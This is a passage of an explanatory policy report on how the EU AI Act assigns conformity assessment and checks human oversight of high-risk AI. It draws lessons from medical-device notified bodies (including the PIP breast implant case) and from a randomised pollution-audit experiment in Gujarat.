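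Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, but write in a personal capacity. More outside assessment would probably give their employer more certifiers to accredit. They wrote before the EU adopted the law, but their criticisms are specific enough to check against the final text.

Jacobs and colleagues' main complaint was that many product laws were written before anyone expected AI in toys or lifts. Under some of the procedures, the assessor examines the product but doesn't audit the manufacturer's quality management system. They argue that this is inadequate for AI that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because a single inspection can't show how it will behave later. The assessor also has to know how the manufacturer deals with unexpected behaviour, and return to check whether it follows its own procedures.

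The Commission's proposal for the amendments would have added an assessment of the quality management system but dropped the rules on examining technical documentation and carrying out tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some manufacturers could then pass without anyone assessing the AI system itself. The final text addresses their main complaint, at least in its wording, because it keeps the rules on documentation and tests and adds both the quality management assessment and later surveillance.

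Most custom-made medical devices don't need an outside assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so AI in them doesn't count as high-risk and isn't subject to the human oversight requirement. Jacobs and colleagues wanted this corrected urgently, but the amendments didn't change it. This gap doesn't affect a scan reader sold to hospitals in general.

Some product laws, such as the one on toys, also let manufacturers do without a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that on a literal reading, AI in such products might not count as high-risk. They argued for the opposite reading, and the final text supports them. A product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer does without a notified body, but the manufacturer must then also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

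The European Union's amending regulation removed machinery from this route and placed it in a group of products, including vehicles, to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

For the products that remain, the Commission has until August 2027 to decide how far to use its power to limit Article 14. Limiting the article could reduce what a notified body checks in the scan reader, but the power doesn't extend to the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers.

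### Biometric systems and the police

The biometric category covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics. The provider needs a notified body if no suitable standards or common specifications exist, or if it hasn't fully applied those that do. It may choose any notified body designated for the work.

If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority (the EDPS for EU institutions) acts as the notified body. This is the only case in Article 43 where a public authority has to do the assessment. But tools that help police judge the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend fall under internal control, as do tools that help officials examine asylum applications. The rule also applies only "for the purposes of" the notified-body procedure, so a company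 that has fully applied the standards and chooses internal control could apparently sell face recognition to the police with no outside assessment.

Where the public authority assesses a system, the provider can't choose a more lenient assessor. But the same authority investigates the system after sale, so it would be judging its own approval.

For exceptional reasons such as public security, any market surveillance authority can temporarily allow a listed system onto its national market before the assessment is complete, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases, the police can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

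### Does the AI Office review systems centrally?

The 2026 amendments made the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, by the company or corporate group that developed the model. Several exceptions apply to this group, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

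Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is also responsible for assessing these systems before sale if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The few systems this covers are mainly biometric, such as an emotion-recognition tool that a company builds on its own model. The scan reader is a regulated product, so it is outside the first group even if its provider built it on its own general-purpose model. A ranking tool could come under the AI Office's supervision, for example as part of a very large professional networking site, but its provider would still assess it through internal control.

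Even for those, the Commission "shall entrust" the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly for the assessment. If the notified body does the job badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

This is closer to private review commissioned by a public authority than to central review. Unlike in the ordinary procedure, the provider doesn't seem free to pick its assessor. The Act doesn't explain how the Commission will choose one or whether the provider will have a say. The notified body has a reason to satisfy the Commission, which can give it more work or take work away, but its income still comes from the companies it assesses.

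The AI Office has stronger powers after a system is sold. Its officials can enter a provider's premises, question staff, demand access to the system and impose fines. But it has sole responsibility for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. An employer that bought its ranking tool from another company remains under national supervision. If the employer's recruiters approved the tool's rankings without checking them, the AI Office would be responsible for the tool's design and a national authority for the recruiters' working conditions, even though the two together might have caused the failure.

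### What a notified body examines

Annex VII of the Act sets out the full notified-body procedure. The provider submits its quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must report any planned changes to it.

The notified body then examines the documentation. It can get full access to the provider's training and test data where relevant to its task. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can get access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

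If the notified body finds no problems, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products. It then periodically audits the quality management system and may test the AI system again. Most of these rules now apply to the scan reader too, together with medical device law.

The technical documentation must include an assessment and details of the human oversight measures the system needs. It must also contain test reports and the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other relevant requirements. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so a notified body could reasonably expect the file to include some measurement of it. If the scan reader's provider submitted only a description of the override button, the notified body could ask for a trial in which radiologists read scans with seeded errors. Annex VII would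 support that request, but the notified body could also accept the description and issue the certificate without a trial.

Whether the notified body asks will depend partly on its expertise. The amending regulation lists codes that define which systems each notified body may assess. A body assessing the scan reader would need the code for medical devices, and could combine it with a code for AI that processes images and video. Other codes cover areas such as text, audio and generative AI. None covers human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so a body's designation won't show whether it knows how to test how well a radiologist catches errors.

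Jacobs and colleagues are more confident about competence. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers that bodies carrying out Annex VII assessments be accredited under a standard for product certifiers. Jacobs and colleagues consider this standard suitable because it covers both technical and organisational matters. But it covers the provider's organisation, whereas the radiologists work for the hospital.

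### The check stops at the provider

Annex VII gives the notified body a right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but no right to enter a hospital to see how radiologists use the scan reader.

Changes at the hospital don't trigger a new assessment either. The provider needs one after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change to the AI system itself. If the hospital halved the time its radiologists have for each scan, they might miss many more errors, but the certificate would remain valid.

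Laux and Ruschemeier find the same mismatch in the rules on automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, most of the training and the working environment, which also affect how much people rely on a machine. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty to enable awareness of automation bias. They argue that the deployer's duty to assign competent, trained and supported staff should include an equivalent obligation for the causes it controls. This is a plausible reading, but it wouldn't bring the hospital into the conformity assessment, because Article 43 has no procedure for assessing deployers.

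A notified body can still learn something about the hospital indirectly. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems, and their procedures for this are part of the quality management system. During a later audit, the notified body could ask the scan reader's provider how often radiologists override the system and whether hospitals have reported missed bleeds. The answers would omit errors that nobody noticed or that hospitals didn't report. The Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by September 2027. If the template included detection rates from seeded errors, notified bodies would have much better evidence.

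Providers could also measure oversight in a real workplace before sale. The Act allows them to test listed systems in real-world conditions, alone or with future deployers. The amendments extended this to many regulated products, including medical devices. A provider could therefore arrange a trial at a hospital, subject to medical device law, and give the results to its notified body. Such trials are optional, and their results might not hold in other workplaces.

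### Why automation bias is hard to prove

Checking human oversight at the deployer therefore falls mostly to the authorities that can act after a system is sold. They would have to show that someone had broken a legal duty, and Laux and Ruschemeier explain why this is difficult with automation bias.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must also find out whether its measures work. They reject the argument that, because awareness is a state of mind, a provider does its part by including a warning in the instructions. If they are right, evidence that automation bias occurred could help to show that the provider or deployer had failed in its duty.

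But one bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. The tired radiologist who missed a bleed after the system marked the scan as clear might have missed it without the system too. To tell the difference, an investigator would need many decisions, or an experiment that recreated the working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive in most cases. Courts have no standard test for automation bias to rely on. Psychologists have a well-known test for unconscious associations, such as those involving race, but they disagree about how well it predicts behaviour.

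Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told about automation bias, or check the time stamps for signs of inattention, such as a long run of scans each approved within seconds. Their doubts about experiments mainly concern reconstructing a failure afterwards. A hospital that routinely inserted deliberate errors to test its overseers would already have figures from before the incident, and an authority could ask for them.

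In hiring, the lack of an agreed right answer makes proof even harder. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, the provider of a selection tool treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, and with such small numbers, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law sets no fixed percentage, since courts have relied more on context than on statistics. An authority would struggle to prove that a recruiter who accepted this shortlist had deferred too much to the tool.

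Data protection law may also let regulators check human oversight. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person formally makes that final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a provider and deployer could meet the AI Act's duties on automation bias and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. Even if only the provider checked the ranking tool before sale, a data protection authority could still ask how much the employer's recruiters depend on its scores.

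### How standards decide who checks

Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. An authority can still challenge it, but has to show that the system falls short.

Standards also affect who does the checking. With a full set of standards, the provider of a biometric system can switch from a notified body to internal control, and some manufacturers of regulated products can avoid a notified body too. If the oversight standard were a list of design features, a company selling face recognition could implement the list, assess itself and be presumed to comply with the oversight requirement, without anyone measuring how many false matches the overseers catch. Self-assessment would be less worrying if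 the standard required a measured detection rate.

The Commission can adopt common specifications, which create the same presumption, if the standards are late or don't do enough to protect fundamental rights. But it can do so only while no published standard covers the requirement and none is likely to within a reasonable time, so it has less scope to act once a weak standard has been published.

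Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people interact with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on automation bias and other problems, such as algorithm aversion. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be best, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require this for every high-risk system. Their alternative is a checklist based on current research and verified by psychologists, which would still not measure how many errors a hospital's radiologists miss.

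## How well have notified bodies checked medical devices?

The AI Act's oversight rules don't apply yet, so notified bodies have no track record of checking human oversight under them. But they have assessed medical devices for about thirty years, and a notified body for medical devices will usually assess the scan reader too.

### How a manufacturer gets a certificate

A 1993 directive set up the EU's general system for regulating medical devices, and a stricter regulation adopted in 2017 kept its main principles. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare their own products compliant, while a notified body has to confirm that riskier devices comply.

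The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* (Stange and Julian, 2026) describes the process from a notified body's perspective, since Stange works for one, TÜV SÜD in Germany. After an initial review of the application, the notified body checks that it has the staff for the job, sends a quotation and signs an agreement with the manufacturer. Its auditors then usually visit the manufacturer to examine the quality management system, while specialists such as clinicians assess the technical documentation off site. The notified body also tests devices taken from the factory or the market. If the assessment is successful, it issues a certificate.

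A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, whichever country designated the body. In the early 2010s, a manufacturer hoping for an easy assessment could choose from about 75 bodies.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD.

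Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that a notified body in this position had to inspect the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design file, and return periodically to check that the manufacturer still followed the approved system. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the dates in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP submitted the design of its silicone implants on 25 February 2004 and had its certificate by 15 March, less than three weeks later. The design specified a gel from the supplier NuSil.

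By then PIP had been filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone for over a year, so those implants did not match the design TÜV had approved. Criminal investigators later dated the switch to October 2002.

TÜV warned PIP before its visits, though any checker can struggle with a company that sets out to deceive it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants during that period. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach. According to the French courts, PIP's staff hid the industrial gel when they knew auditors were coming and otherwise took few precautions.

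The French courts, drawing on the criminal investigation, gave a more damaging account of the records. They found that TÜV's auditors did check PIP's purchasing. PIP's orders of NuSil gel had dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. Yet that year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

The Cour de cassation relied on a finding that PIP removed the industrial gel from its purchasing database but left the figures for NuSil's medical gel unchanged. Anyone who compared the recorded gel purchases with the number of implants made could have seen that the implants must contain something else, and a call to NuSil would have confirmed it. This finding contradicts Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, who write that PIP falsified invoices so that it seemed to be buying the expected amount of medical gel.

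The auditors had other reasons to be suspicious. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling from the same day, describes repeated problems with sterilisation, the monitoring of incidents and the handling of complaints. TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company working as a subcontractor, did most of the auditing. Its auditors played down the problems they found and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. The subcontractor had done business with PIP since 1997 and had grown closer to it. It also set the fee that PIP paid to the notified body.

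In its appeal, TÜV listed further facts that the lower court had held against it. Two auditors had taken part in audits of PIP and also managed the financial side of the certification. PIP had received a 31% discount on a training course at its premises because a TÜV auditor attended. TÜV argued that none of this showed a lack of independence.

These facts fit the usual pattern of capture, in which an auditor gradually comes to favour the companies it checks. But they don't prove that money made the auditors lenient, because overworked or trusting auditors might have missed the same signs.

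The French public agency responsible for the safety of health products received information about possible problems in 2009 and discovered the gel substitution during a two-day inspection in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and French courts later convicted its managers of fraud.

### What did TÜV owe the patients?

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was bankrupt, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she couldn't show that her own implants had contained industrial gel. The appeal court held that TÜV owed patients no duty of care, because its work served to get products onto the market.

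Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required. The answer, in February 2017, had three parts:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although the directive allowed it to do all of these.
- It did have to be alert. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
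- The purpose of its work was to protect patients, but national law would decide whether patients could claim damages from it.

Schmitt's claim failed in Germany later that year. In France, claims against TÜV eventually succeeded after the courts had changed their position more than once. The table draws on statements by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) and the two rulings from 2023.

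| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV did nothing wrong |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in two other cases | TÜV is liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Annuls the 2015 decision and sends the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Upholds the 2017 judgments against TÜV |
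| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upholds the findings of fault but annuls parts of both 2021 rulings |

The 2023 rulings sent some questions back because the appeal courts had contradicted themselves about dates. The Aix court, for example, had held TÜV responsible for certified implants from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002.

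TÜV's defence had some merit. TÜV argued that auditors work by sampling, and that comparing PIP's purchases with its production was more complicated than it sounded. PIP bought several silicone gels from NuSil and made several kinds of implant, and an auditor would also have had to allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. In TÜV's view, a notified body had to make this comparison only if there were already signs of a problem with the gel.

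The French courts replied that the signs were in records the auditors had checked. This settles the matter for PIP, but the EU court's rule requires a notified body to investigate further when it has evidence of a problem, so a body that looks at very little will rarely have to do more. The general duty of diligence limits this, but a court can only apply it after something has gone wrong.

Liability could still encourage notified bodies to check manufacturers more carefully. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total, although the Cour de cassation later reopened the question of damages in one of the cases. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023) reports that the same appeal court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 in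 2023. These are large sums for a company that earns its income from certification fees. But the awards came more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, and an auditor deciding in 2004 whether to write a difficult report would hardly have considered a penalty so far off.

### The fake hip

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph went undercover to test the approval system with a hip implant they had invented. According to Kyhlstedt (2022), in *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, the exercise showed how a manufacturer could get round the controls and have a sub-standard product approved. Jeremy Hunt, then the UK's health secretary, called this a "worrying and completely unacceptable weakness" in the system.

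The fake hip tested notified bodies with a single planted error, so it showed that their checks could fail but not how often. If manufacturers choose their notified body and one certificate gives access to the whole EU market, a manufacturer with a bad product needs only one lenient body, even if the other 74 are excellent. An average failure rate would therefore be the wrong measure.

National authorities were supposed to keep weak notified bodies out. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined these authorities in assessing the bodies they had designated. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers. Over several years, the number of bodies working under the 1993 directive fell from 75 to 58, which Kyhlstedt attributes to the closer scrutiny.

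The number of notified bodies fell by almost a quarter, to 58, which suggests that some national authorities had designated bodies too readily or had stopped monitoring them afterwards. But the fall is weak evidence about the quality of the checks. Some bodies may have left because they didn't want to pay for stricter procedures, and those that stayed were not necessarily the best at finding bad devices.

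### Do devices approved in Europe fail more often?

The PIP and fake hip cases show how notified bodies can fail, but not how well they usually perform. The obvious comparison is with the United States, where a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the riskier devices itself.

Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, searched for every study with data on how the US or EU system performed. They found 20, and all but one covered the FDA. There was almost no rigorous evidence on the EU, mainly because notified bodies generally don't publish the data behind their decisions. When one team asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK for basic information, including the clinical evidence and the name of the body that had approved the device, only four manufacturers supplied it.

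In 2025, the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* again found very little evidence on approvals in the EU, for the same reason.

High-risk devices tended to reach patients earlier in Europe. In one of the studies that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, 23 devices had approval in both the EU and the US, and all were approved in the EU first, by an average of 3.5 years. Another five had EU approval when the FDA rejected them. The study found no reports of safety problems with those five in France, Germany or the UK, and concluded that the European system was faster without being more dangerous, but five devices are far too few to support that conclusion.

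*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) covers 27 devices newly approved in the EU. Only seven also had US approval, and the two approvals were three to seven years apart. The researchers had no access to the clinical data that the notified bodies had seen, so they had to use assessments that Austria had made when deciding whether to pay for the treatments.

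Manufacturers preferred the European system. In an industry-funded survey of 204 companies, 75% rated their experience with it as excellent or very good, compared with 16% for the FDA. This could mean that notified bodies were efficient or that they were undemanding, and the survey doesn't show which.

In the best-known comparison of safety, published in the BMJ in 2016, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved first or only in the EU, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 approved first in the US. After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, they estimated that the first group had safety alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of the second. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2.

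This is the strongest evidence against the European system, but it doesn't necessarily show that notified bodies check devices badly. Manufacturers decide where to apply first, and they may take their riskier devices to Europe. Even the same product may be safer by the time it reaches the US, because the manufacturer has had several years to correct early faults.

Recalls are also a poor measure of safety. A recall happens only if someone notices a fault, reports it and persuades the company or an authority to act, so a careful system can have more recalls than a careless one. The EU also had no central reporting system for device problems when Kramer and colleagues wrote. One industry-funded study had to estimate the number of European recalls by multiplying the total from a handful of countries by 1.66.

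The most important problem here is that the two systems differed in what they required as well as in who did the checking. The US expected clinical trials for the highest-risk devices, while the EU often required only evidence that a device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A public agency applying the European rules might have approved the same devices.

Comparing notified bodies with the FDA also leaves out a third option, no outside check at all. Kyhlstedt discusses smartphone apps that assess the risk of skin cancer. A systematic review had found their accuracy poor and variable, yet they were sold in Europe with the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. Kyhlstedt argues that the legal requirements were adequate and that the problem was probably the lack of an outside check, since the manufacturers had put their apps in the lowest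 risk class and certified them themselves. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the apps were not compared with any that had gone through a notified body. It is still relevant to the ranking tool, whose provider will also do its own assessment.

### Stricter rules and a long queue

The 2017 regulation was partly a response to scandals like PIP. It set more detailed requirements for notified bodies, including for the expertise of their staff. European experts help assess each body before a national authority can designate it, and national and EU authorities then review it every year. The regulation also made unannounced audits of manufacturers compulsory at least once every five years.

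The regulation also gave notified bodies much more work by raising the risk class of many devices, particularly software. Kyhlstedt cites a comparison by a Dutch government institute in which 24 of 33 kinds of software in the lowest class moved into one that requires a notified body.

The first notified body qualified under the new regulation in January 2019, and by February 2020 there were only 11. By May 2025 there were 50, according to Stange and Julian, still fewer than the 58 that had remained under the old directive.

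Applications grew faster than the notified bodies could handle them:

| | Summer 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received since 2020 | about 13,000 | more than 26,000 |
| Certificates issued | 3,900 | 8,900 |

The difference between the two rows grew from about 9,000 to more than 17,000 in a year. Some manufacturers will have withdrawn or failed, so not all of these applications were waiting for a decision. But the queue was clearly long, and in summer 2024 three-quarters of product certifications took more than a year.

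Stange and Julian blame much of the delay on manufacturers. Three-quarters of notified bodies reported that the applications they received were at most half complete. Manufacturers might describe the problem differently, since the figure comes from notified bodies and one of the two authors works for one. Both sides could be contributing to the delay, because stricter rules require more work from manufacturers and notified bodies.

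The EU dealt with the shortage by giving manufacturers more time. Under certain conditions, devices with certificates from the old system can stay on sale until December 2027 if they are in the higher risk classes and until December 2028 otherwise. It will therefore have taken more than ten years from the adoption of the new regulation for all devices to meet it. Raising the standard for checkers removed some weak ones, but it also left many products with only the old, weaker check for years.

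In December 2025 the Commission proposed another reform of the medical device rules. RAPS's *Convergence* (2026), a report on a conference panel of Commission, industry and notified body experts, still described it as a proposal.

### Usability tests and the scan reader

Medical device law already has something close to a test of human oversight. Manufacturers must reduce the risks that arise from how people use a device, taking into account users' training and working environment. They can show this by following an international standard, IEC 62366, which Niemiec (2022) describes in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*. During development, the manufacturer repeatedly tries out the interface with users and improves it. A final evaluation then tests the finished interface, in a real or simulated workplace, in situations where a mistake could cause harm.

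An obvious situation to include would be a scan that shows a bleed but that the system has marked as clear. The manufacturer could measure how often radiologists notice the bleed, and the detection rate would go into the file that the notified body examines. In principle, this would not require any new kind of test.

Such a detection rate would probably be imprecise. Suppose 15 radiologists each see one scan that the AI has wrongly marked as clear, and nine of them catch the error. The measured rate is 60%, but the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. A result like this could reveal a very bad interface, but it couldn't show that oversight works well.

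The notified body might not look at the test. Under the 2017 regulation, it reviews the technical documentation of every new product in the highest risk class, but only a sample from each category of device in the two middle classes. Software that informs a diagnosis belongs in the lower middle class by default, in the upper middle class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in the highest class if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A missed brain bleed can kill, which points to the highest class, but Niemiec expects most AI devices to end up in the two middle classes.

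A device's class depends on the purpose its manufacturer states, and Stange and Julian report that the wording of that purpose often leads to long discussions. The AI Act's rules on examining documentation may lead notified bodies to check more files for AI devices than they otherwise would.

### Failures that leave no trace

When a notified body misses a problem with a medical device, investigators can usually examine the physical product later. Even so, PIP's implants attracted little attention for years. In its appeal, TÜV cited a report in which the French authorities put the implants' cumulative rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other manufacturers' rates. The authorities noticed an increase only at the end of 2009. But once they suspected the gel, they could inspect the factory and find out what was in the implants.

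A failure of human oversight may leave no comparable evidence. Even if a patient's condition later reveals a missed bleed, the hospital could easily blame the miss on a difficult scan, and wrongly rejecting a job applicant may leave no sign at all.

This makes a rule like the one in Schmitt's case a weak basis for checking oversight. If a notified body has to investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, it might never have to investigate, because nobody would produce that evidence unless someone routinely looked for it.

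PIP's accounts suggest that auditors could start with a cheap check, comparing two numbers that should match. Suppose a hospital says its radiologists spend two minutes on each scan, but its log records one of them approving 400 scans in an eight-hour shift. At two minutes each, those scans would have taken more than 13 hours. An auditor could spot the discrepancy without a psychologist or an experiment. However, the comparison would only catch impossibly fast oversight, and a radiologist who took the full two minutes could still miss most of the errors.

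Liability would also be harder to use for AI oversight. The Aix court turned away 6,205 women because their documents didn't establish that they had received the implant model TÜV had certified. Those women at least knew they had implants, whereas a rejected job applicant would have to prove that the tool had ranked them wrongly and that the recruiter should have noticed, probably without ever having seen the ranking.

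## What happens when the checked firm chooses and pays its auditor?

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland's fees for more than a decade, and TÜV's auditors never noticed that many of its breast implants contained industrial silicone. It is tempting to conclude that the money made them lenient. But an auditor can give a bad firm a clean report for at least three reasons:

- The auditor is dishonest, and either hides a problem or avoids looking for it.
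- The auditor lacks the skill to notice the problem.
- The auditor follows a checklist that misses the point, and answers every question correctly without learning that anything is wrong.

An audit of the tired radiologist could fail in any of these three ways. The auditor could see that the radiologist approves scans within seconds and leave this out of the report, or could see the time stamps and not realise what they mean. The auditor could also truthfully record a stop button and a training certificate because the checklist covers nothing else. Changing who pays the auditor mainly helps with dishonesty. Unskilled auditors need better training, and a poor checklist has to be rewritten.

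### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on dishonesty comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution have had to send the regulator an audit every year. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

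In practice, the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

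1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

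The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the back-check from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Readings that were too high could offset readings that were too low, so the formula penalised consistent bias more than careless measurement.

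Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors didn't know this could happen.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

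"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors in the old system seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. They reported only 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

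Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. These firms could evidently report high pollution when they had a reason to, so lack of skill can't explain the results. The checklist wasn't the main problem either, since it asked for the right numbers and the auditors supplied false ones.

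### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment compared the full package with the old system, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, but they found some weaker evidence on two of them.

Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just when the bonuses started. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

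Random assignment, central payment and the higher fee began together, so the data don't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors got a higher fee without back-checks, they could keep the extra money, or share it with the plant, and still invent their readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. A randomly assigned auditor wouldn't take proper measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost. This reasoning is plausible but untested, so a government that copied only random assignment couldn't count on the same results.

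### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports. It came almost entirely from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

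The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because they had most to fear from the regulator. The regulator threatened closure or had the electricity cut off in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a public authority was likely to act on them.

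Gujarat adopted a version of the new system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. The Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reported that the guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also provide for assigning auditors at random. But they allow auditors to carry out audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, and leave fees to later guidelines. It isn't clear how a company can assign an audit if the auditor is chosen at random.

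*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for not requiring audit reports to be published and for letting an official's findings override an auditor's. The first criticism is stronger, because outsiders can't check an unpublished report against anything. Letting officials overrule auditors could be useful if the officials repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

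### Garages that want repeat customers

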